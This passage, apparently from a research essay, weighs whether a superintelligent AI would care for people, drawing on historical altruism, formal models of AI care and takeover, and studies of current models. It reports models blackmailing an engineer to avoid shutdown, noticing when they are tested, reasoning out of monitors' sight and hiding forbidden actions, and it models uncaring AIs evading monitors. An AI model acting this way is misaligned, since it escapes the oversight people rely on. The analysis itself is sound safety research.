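So it is unclear whether power changes what people care about. A simpler explanation for Bendahan and colleagues' first study is that leaders with more power had more chances to act on selfish wishes they already had. If so, the main thing to know about a party about to become powerful is how much it already cares about others.

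### Britain and the slave trade

Britain gave up far more to suppress the Atlantic slave trade than the few dollars people risk in laboratory games. British ships had dominated the trade for much of the 18th century. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and the navy then spent about sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading, freeing roughly 150,000 people from captured ships.

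In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, or slightly more than one year's income in total. Their estimate included lost trade and higher sugar prices as well as naval patrols. About 5,000 Britons also died. Kaufmann and Pape looked for a strategic or commercial motive that could explain this but found none.

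Kaufmann and Pape do not attribute Britain's campaign against slavery to a general love of humanity either. The core of the movement consisted of Protestant Dissenters and evangelicals who thought slavery was a sin corrupting Britain and wanted above all to reform their own society. Many people shared their disgust, and nearly 400,000 signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792. But the campaign lasted because the parties in Parliament were closely matched, which gave a committed minority the leverage to protect enslaved people, who had none themselves. Governments needed the votes of the members who cared most about slavery, and acted against it to get them. Kaufmann and Pape call this "saintly logrolling".

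Enslaved people had some power to retaliate. In 1831 tens of thousands of them rebelled in Jamaica, and two years later Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire, partly because many members now thought that keeping it would be dangerous. Even then, Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. But Africans being carried to Brazil or Cuba on other countries' ships could not threaten Britain in this way, and the navy's patrols were mostly for their benefit.

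### Care for disabled people

People have long looked after badly disabled companions. Between 3,500 and 4,000 years ago, a young man at Man Bac in northern Vietnam lost the use of his legs and most of the use of his arms, but lived for about another ten years. Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham (2011), who studied his skeleton, concluded that others must have fed, washed and turned him all that time, in a community that lived by fishing, hunting and keeping a few animals. Much earlier, a Neanderthal at Shanidar Cave in Iraq reached middle age despite a withered arm, a bad limp and probably one blind eye.

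The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler warned in 1991 against inferring compassion from skeletons. A man who could not hunt might still have minded children or told people where to find water, and a skeleton cannot show whether his companions were kind to him. People whose group abandoned them young are also less likely to leave skeletons that interest researchers. These doubts apply less to the man found at Man Bac than to most cases, because so little of his body still worked, but his carers were probably relatives or lifelong neighbors.

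Rich countries now spend about 2% of national income on public benefits for people who are disabled or too ill to work, most of whom are strangers to the taxpayers who support them. Taxpayers may partly be insuring themselves, as in Peter Vanderschraaf's model, since anyone can have a stroke. Insurance explains less of the support for people disabled from birth, because adult taxpayers no longer face that risk themselves, though parents may worry about future children. Disabled people have also fought for their own rights. In 1990 protesters left their wheelchairs and crawled up the steps of the US Capitol to demand a civil rights law, which Congress passed a few months later.

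This kind of concern can collapse. Germany pioneered public insurance for sickness and disability, but under the Nazis it killed at least 250,000 disabled people. Many of the killers were doctors and nurses, and the killings followed years of propaganda about what each patient cost healthy people.

### Foreign aid

Very poor people abroad cannot vote in rich countries, and few taxpayers there expect to become as poor as they are. In 2024 the main donor governments gave about 0.33% of their national income in official aid, equivalent to $165 from someone earning $50,000. The United Nations set a target of 0.7% in 1970, and only four of these donors met it in 2024.

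Even some of this aid was a form of exchange. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006) found that US aid to a developing country rises by 59% when it takes one of the temporary seats on the UN Security Council, where its vote is useful to the United States. Donor countries also count as aid some of the cost of housing refugees within their own borders.

The largest donors then cut back. In 2025 the United States ended more than 80% of the programs run by its aid agency, USAID, and closed the agency. Britain decided to reduce its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, and Germany cut its aid budget in both 2025 and 2026. Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Lancet* that the American cuts could cause about 14 million extra deaths by 2030, with a plausible range of roughly 8 million to 20 million, including the deaths of about 4.5 million children under five.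 They assumed that the cuts would last and that nobody else would fill the gap, so the true number could be much lower. American aid had cost less than 0.25% of national income, and the people who depended on it had almost no way to prevent the cuts.

### Concern, reputation or a misfiring instinct

People who help the helpless may care about them, may want others to think well of them, or may be following instincts that evolved for dealing with partners who could repay. Reputation explains part of human generosity. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) arranged a dictator game so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, gifts fell by about half. Some people still gave, and several hundred Americans a year donate a kidney to a stranger, some of them anonymously. A donor can still enjoy thinking of herself as generous, but only if she already values generosity.

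The idea of a misfiring instinct starts from the fact that our ancestors could seldom be sure they would never see someone again. Suppose that being kind to a stranger who never returns loses you 1 point, while being unkind to someone who would have become a long-term partner loses you 10. Kindness is then the better choice whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in eleven. Andrew Delton and colleagues (2011) simulated the evolution of such decisions and found that generosity toward apparent strangers evolved easily, even though the simulated people gained nothing from it when they never met the stranger again.

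An AI that could reliably predict whom it would need again would not make this mistake. However, Delton's account explains where a motive came from, and explains little about what the motive is now. A couple may love their adopted daughter because humans evolved strong feelings for children in their care, who were usually their own. The couple know that she is not their biological child, and they do not love her less for it.

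C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1981) tried to observe the motive directly. Students watched a woman named Elaine apparently receiving painful electric shocks, and could offer to take the rest in her place. Some were free to leave after watching only two of the ten rounds, so they could easily have escaped the sight. Among these, 10 of the 11 who had been led to think Elaine was very like themselves offered to take the shocks, compared with 2 of the 11 who thought she was very different. The numbers are tiny, but it is hard to see what the ten expected to gain. The experiment also suggests how narrow such concern can be, since a questionnaire showing that Elaine had different tastes and values was enough to remove most of it, and an AI might find people far stranger than those students found Elaine.

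### How far the circle expands

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that evolution gave people concern for their relatives and for partners who return favors, and that reasoning can extend this concern to others. On his account, people have to justify their actions to each other, and "because it suits me" convinces nobody else. Once they look for reasons that an outsider could accept, they find it hard to explain why only their own family, tribe or species should count. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up somewhere they did not intend to go. If he is right, an AI that reasoned better than people might care about more beings than they do.

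Reasoning can show someone that her moral principles apply more widely than she thought, but only if she already holds those principles. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could reason flawlessly and never conclude that it had to care about anyone. Even among people, who do hold such principles, the range of those they care about has shrunk at times as well as grown.

Allen Buchanan and the philosopher Russell Powell offer an explanation for this in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that whether people are tribal or inclusive depends on their circumstances rather than being fixed by nature. Signs of danger from outsiders, such as disease, violence or competition for scarce food, make people more tribal. An inclusive morality, which they compare to a luxury good, can develop where people are safe and prosperous. It can be lost if those conditions disappear, and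 leaders can undermine it by persuading people that outsiders are a threat.

Britain's aid cut fits Buchanan and Powell's explanation well, since the government made it to pay for defense when it feared Russia. The ban on the slave trade fits less well, because Parliament passed it during a long war with Napoleon and the later campaign against the trade was expensive. Man Bac was hardly prosperous either, but the young man there belonged to the group, and Buchanan and Powell are explaining concern for outsiders.

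A much stronger AI would be about as safe and rich as any party has ever been, which on their account would favor inclusion. But safety only removes an obstacle to concern. That may be enough in humans, who already have some sympathy and a habit of moral argument, but an AI without these would have no concern that safety could expand.

If an AI had about as much concern for people as people have for distant strangers, what it gave them would depend on how much it had. Rich countries gave 0.33% of their income in 2024. If the AI were confined to Earth and left people the same share of the land, more than eight billion people would have an area about the size of Spain. Britain's 1.8% would be about the size of Argentina. But if the AI could collect all the Sun's light, 0.33% of it would be more than six million times as much as Earth receives now. A little concern could then keep people very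 comfortable, provided they had survived the period when the AI still wanted the land they were living on.

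## Whether AI systems can be given such concern, and whether it would last

Evolution and upbringing gave people their concern for those who cannot repay them. An AI has had neither, so any concern it has for people must come from how people build and train it. Some researchers would rather rely on this concern for safety than on trade or control.

### A mother and her baby

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known proposal of this kind, which is to give AI something like a maternal instinct. AI companies hope to keep their systems submissive, but Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports that Hinton thinks much smarter systems will find ways around any control. He expects AI without a maternal instinct to replace humans. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a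 baby controlling its mother.

A baby can't pay its mother, punish her or leave, so its cries bring help only because she already cares about it. Hinton expects that even if superintelligent AIs could rewrite their own values, most caring ones would keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die, just as a mother would refuse a pill that stopped her loving her child. But an AI whose care was slightly wrong would also protect that flaw. If it cared only about people's comfort, it would resist anyone who tried to make it care about people's freedom.

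Hinton said that biology and social pressure both push mothers to protect their children, according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*. Social pressure would have little effect on an AI that had nothing to fear from people. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether people have a maternal instinct at all, and Hinton admits he doesn't know how to give one to a machine.

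The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called Geoffrey Hinton's idea of giving AI maternal instincts "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for "human-centered AI" instead. One problem with the comparison is that a good mother gives up her power as her child grows, but people might never catch up with a superintelligence. They would then remain dependent on its care, as well-loved pets depend on their owners.

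Stuart Russell proposes instead an AI that aims only to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. Such an AI would let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want. The AI has less reason to allow this as it becomes surer that it understands people better than they understand themselves. Someone would also still have to give the AI this aim.

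### How much care would be enough

Mohseni measures care as the weight α that an AI gives to human well-being, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goal. Suppose the AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them. As before, κ is its capability and h is the share of resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI. Let b be their well-being at that level. Leaving them the share costs the AI κh of output, so it prefers this to keeping everything only if

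αb > (1 − α)κh,

which rearranges to

α > κh / (κh + b).

On Mohseni's scale, b is about 0.63. The third column below comes from this formula, and the last column comes from a stricter formula for an AI that can decide alone how much to leave.

| AI's capability | Share people need | Care must be above | Care needed if the AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
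| 1,000 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The last column is higher because the first part of the share does people more good than the last part. An AI with a capability of 10 and a care of 0.65 would rather leave people a tenth of the resources than nothing. But it would most prefer to leave them about 6%, which gives them only 73% of their old well-being.

The trend matters more than the exact figures, which depend on the units for output and well-being. A value of 0.99, for example, does not mean that an AI must be 99% devoted to people in any everyday sense. If people keep needing a tenth of the resources, the required care approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable. If their needs shrink as fast as its capability grows, as in the last row, the required care does not change.

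Mohseni's claim that people would eventually need nearly perfect alignment therefore depends on what he calls the premise of insatiable goals. According to this premise, as an AI grows more capable, the value to it of an extra unit of resources rises without limit relative to the unit's value to people. This would be true of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it learns to make a thousand times as many from a ton of steel, then leaving that ton to people means giving up a thousand times as many paperclips. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would soon have them, and could then leave people alone without giving up anything it wanted.

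Mohseni's results depend heavily on this premise. When he let the value of the AI's goal grow with its capability, about 42% of the combinations he tried required a care of at least 0.9, compared with none when he didn't. He supports the premise partly by arguing that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. That is a good reason to expect an AI to want more, but it doesn't show that the AI's desire for another ton of steel would grow as fast as what it could do with the steel. Mohseni accepts that the premise could be false.

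An AI may also care about the wrong thing. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.9 to its own measure of people's well-being, but that measure changes only a tenth as much as their real well-being does. In the model, this AI treats people no better than one that gives a weight of 0.47 to an accurate measure.

People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and it needs some care for them to accept this, even if its goal is easy to satisfy. It needs more care when oversight is more effective, because it then has more to lose. For example, a fifth of people's well-being might depend on keeping control, while the AI has all the bargaining power and would fully achieve its goal without correction. The AI then needs a care of 0.5 if correction works 20% of the time, and 0.8 if it works 80% of the time.

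### Whether a very small amount of kindness would do

In 2023 Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued about whether people could survive if AI cared about them far less than this. Christiano pointed out that humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, and guessed that humanity would spend well over a millionth of its resources on protecting them. An AI willing to spend even a trillionth of its resources on protecting people might spare them unless it had a stronger reason to harm them. Humans, the only intelligent species anyone has been able to check, have this trait, so Christiano saw no reason to be nearly certain that AI would lack it. Companies also train AI to imitate people and reward it for seeming kind.

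He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because an AI that cared a little about people might kill them anyway while fighting for control or industrializing the planet.

Soares replied that an AI could care about what weak creatures want in many different ways, most of which would be bad for people. It might grant their wishes without considering whether this would ruin them. It might also prefer something close to helping people, and spend the trillionth on that instead. Soares doubted that even humans would care in the right way, because he thought they would be tempted to teach a young alien civilization friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

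Christiano answered that when ordinary people see that someone hates their help, they try a different kind. He added that people can avoid killing others without a perfect theory of what those others want. Soares then became somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep people alive, but he thought it might change them to suit itself. Another participant worried that an AI with a trace of kindness could just as easily have a trace of cruelty.

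Christiano seems right that nobody can be confident the amount of kindness would be zero. But a small amount could still leave people with too little. If people received a trillionth of the Sun's light, they would have about 20 times as much energy as humanity uses now, but only one five-hundredth of the light that falls on Earth, which would leave them almost no daylight. A billionth would be twice what Earth receives.

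One calculation requires a care of 0.99 and the other only a trillionth, partly because Mohseni's α determines how much output the AI will give up for a given gain in human well-being. If the AI's goal is insatiable and α is low, it gives up nothing. In the first row of the table, an AI with a care of 0.4 that decides alone leaves people no resources.

Christiano's kindness works more like a budget. Suppose each doubling of the AI's own resources is worth the same to it however much it has, and so is each doubling of people's share x. The AI then chooses x to maximize

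(1 − α) ln(1 − x) + α ln x,

and the best choice is exactly x = α. A weight of one millionth gives people a millionth of everything, however capable the AI becomes. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to charity behaves roughly like this, while a company that maximizes profit does not.

Nobody knows which kind of preference a superintelligence would have. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that when a small reasoning model chose between gambles, it valued money almost in proportion to the amount, as an agent with an insatiable goal would. But the model had no use for the money, and the gambles affected nobody else.

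### What current models do in games

The even splits that Einwiller and colleagues saw when AI models played the dictator game look like a sign of care, but some models gave different shares depending on how the prompt was written. The researchers tested eight models with ten neutral wordings of the request, and varied the amount, the unit and the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek's model stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash was far more generous when the same currency was called "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin", and several models gave more under the standing instructions DeepSeek wrote for its own product.

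All eight models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. The larger problem is that a model loses nothing by giving away half the money, because it has nothing to spend it on.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the generosity inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model gave away 46.4% of the money by default, 49.1% when the prompt described it as generous and 22.1% when described as selfish. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns, or features, to find the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts. They then changed some of those features while the model was deciding.

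Giving changed as the researchers expected. When the prompt said "generous" but they set one group of features to their selfish values, the average gift fell by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the same number of features, picked at random from those they had not classified, reduced it by only 0.6 points. The effect also carried over to other games. In one, where an investor decides how much to entrust to a partner who may keep it all, the model invested 16.4% of its money by default. Pushing its features toward generosity raised this to 43.2%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 2.8%. The same intervention barely changed its answers to arithmetic puzzles.

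So the model's generosity was more than a stock reply to one well-known game. But anyone with access to the model's internals could reduce it, and so could anyone who changed one word of the prompt. A powerful AI might be able to reduce its own generosity or that of its copies.

Models can also take advantage of each other. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents played six games for ten rounds each. In one game, the agents are diners who split a restaurant bill equally. They announce what they plan to order, then each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each earns 3 points if everyone orders the cheap meal and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one, but each agent earns more by ordering the expensive one, whatever the others order.

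| Group | Points per round for the single agent | Points per round for each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama-4-Maverick and four GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama-4-Maverick and four Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude Opus 4.6 and four GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama tended to order cheaply when the others said they would, while the others ordered the expensive meal whatever Llama said. This difference appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Shi and colleagues attribute it to how the models interpreted announcements, with Llama treating them as commitments. Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 each, while five GPT agents earned only 2.00, so Llama was not simply worse at the game.

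The instructions told every agent to maximize its own outcome, which partly explains the models' behavior. Even so, GPT and Claude showed little restraint toward a partner that trusted them. People who hope that AI will spare them out of fairness want it to do so even when fairness conflicts with its instructions or goals.

None of these games gives an AI real power. A model that splits $10 evenly gives up nothing it could use, and it may realize that it is in a test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behavior, but the model had also become much better at noticing when someone was testing it. A more direct test would be to give an AI the power to ignore people and see what it did, but nobody could take the power back if it behaved badly.

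### Whether trained values carry over to new situations

Nobody can safely run that test, so people would have to rely on values learned in ordinary situations carrying over to a very different one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied how well values carry over on a smaller scale. Anthropic had tested its older models in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

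The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. This only reduced its rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. When they added explanations of the values behind the good behavior to the training examples, the rate fell to about 3%.

Then they tried conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as the best examples based on it, with only 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In one step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

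In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. They suspect that models had partly learned from science fiction how an AI behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, so some of its good behavior may have been tied to the character called Claude.

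This is encouraging because it suggests that an AI can learn reasons as well as rules, a little like a person who internalizes a norm. But a good test score can be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic seven months later, in December 2026. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

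In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results for problems that researchers can already measure. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But a superintelligence would differ from today's models in more than size, and no benchmark measures how an AI behaves once people have no power over it.

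One can therefore think well of current models and still worry about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned". Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection, evhub would probably choose Claude's, but remains very worried about future systems.

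### Selection among AIs

Even if a company made an AI that cared about people, it would exist alongside other AIs. Companies copy, modify and retire their systems, and some versions spread further than others. Caring for people takes resources, so versions that care less could have an advantage.

Mohseni models this with two variants. A caring one leaves people a share *a* of its resources and keeps 1 − *a*. An uncaring one leaves them nothing, but monitors catch it with probability *q* and then take away a fraction σ of what it has. On average it keeps 1 − σq. If each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, the uncaring one spreads when

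1 − σq > 1 − a, which means σq < a.

Caring AIs are safe from invasion by uncaring ones only if the expected sanction for not caring is at least as large as the share that caring AIs leave to people. Suppose that share is a tenth. If monitors catch 30% of uncaring AIs and take a fifth of their resources, the expected sanction is 6%, which is too small. An uncaring variant that started as 1% of the population would become the majority after 106 generations. If the monitors took half instead, the expected sanction would be 15% and the variant would die out.

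This works less well if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, because uncaring AIs would not report each other, and the chance of detection would fall as they spread. In the last example, uncaring AIs die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

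Detection may also get harder as AI improves. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. If the chance of catching an uncaring AI fell from 30% to 15%, deterring it would require a penalty of two-thirds of its resources when caught. Below 10%, even taking all its resources would not deter it.

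Caring AIs can also weaken each other's efforts. If several of them want people to do well but don't mind which of them helps, each would rather leave it to the others. The most caring give the most and so grow the slowest. In Mohseni's model, one very caring AI would not be enough to protect people. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to the level they need to be as well off as they were before AI, or lower.

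He also simulated a population in which 80% of the AIs started with a care of 0.99 or more. People's average well-being stayed above its pre-AI level until the AIs were about 78% independent when the mix stayed fixed, but only until they were about 36% independent with fast selection.

At present, selection probably favors AIs that seem kind, since customers like them and companies can retire the others. Mohseni counts both customer preference and retirement as sanctions. This kind of selection is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection, and it could continue for as long as people decide which systems get copied. But people can select only for what they can observe, so they would select an AI that merely acted kind as readily as one that was kind.

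Selection might also never start. A single AI that controlled everything could copy itself exactly and prevent rivals from appearing, so its care would face no competition. That would be good for people if the AI had the right kind of care, but any flaw in that care would be very hard to correct.

Christiano's very small kindness would be much harder for selection to remove, because it takes so few of the AIs' resources. Without sanctions, an uncaring variant that started at 1% would need 44 generations to overtake AIs that left a tenth of their resources to people, but about 4.6 million generations to overtake AIs that left a millionth. Selection against care would therefore be strongest early on, while the AIs still depended on Earth's land and energy and people needed the largest share of what the AIs had.
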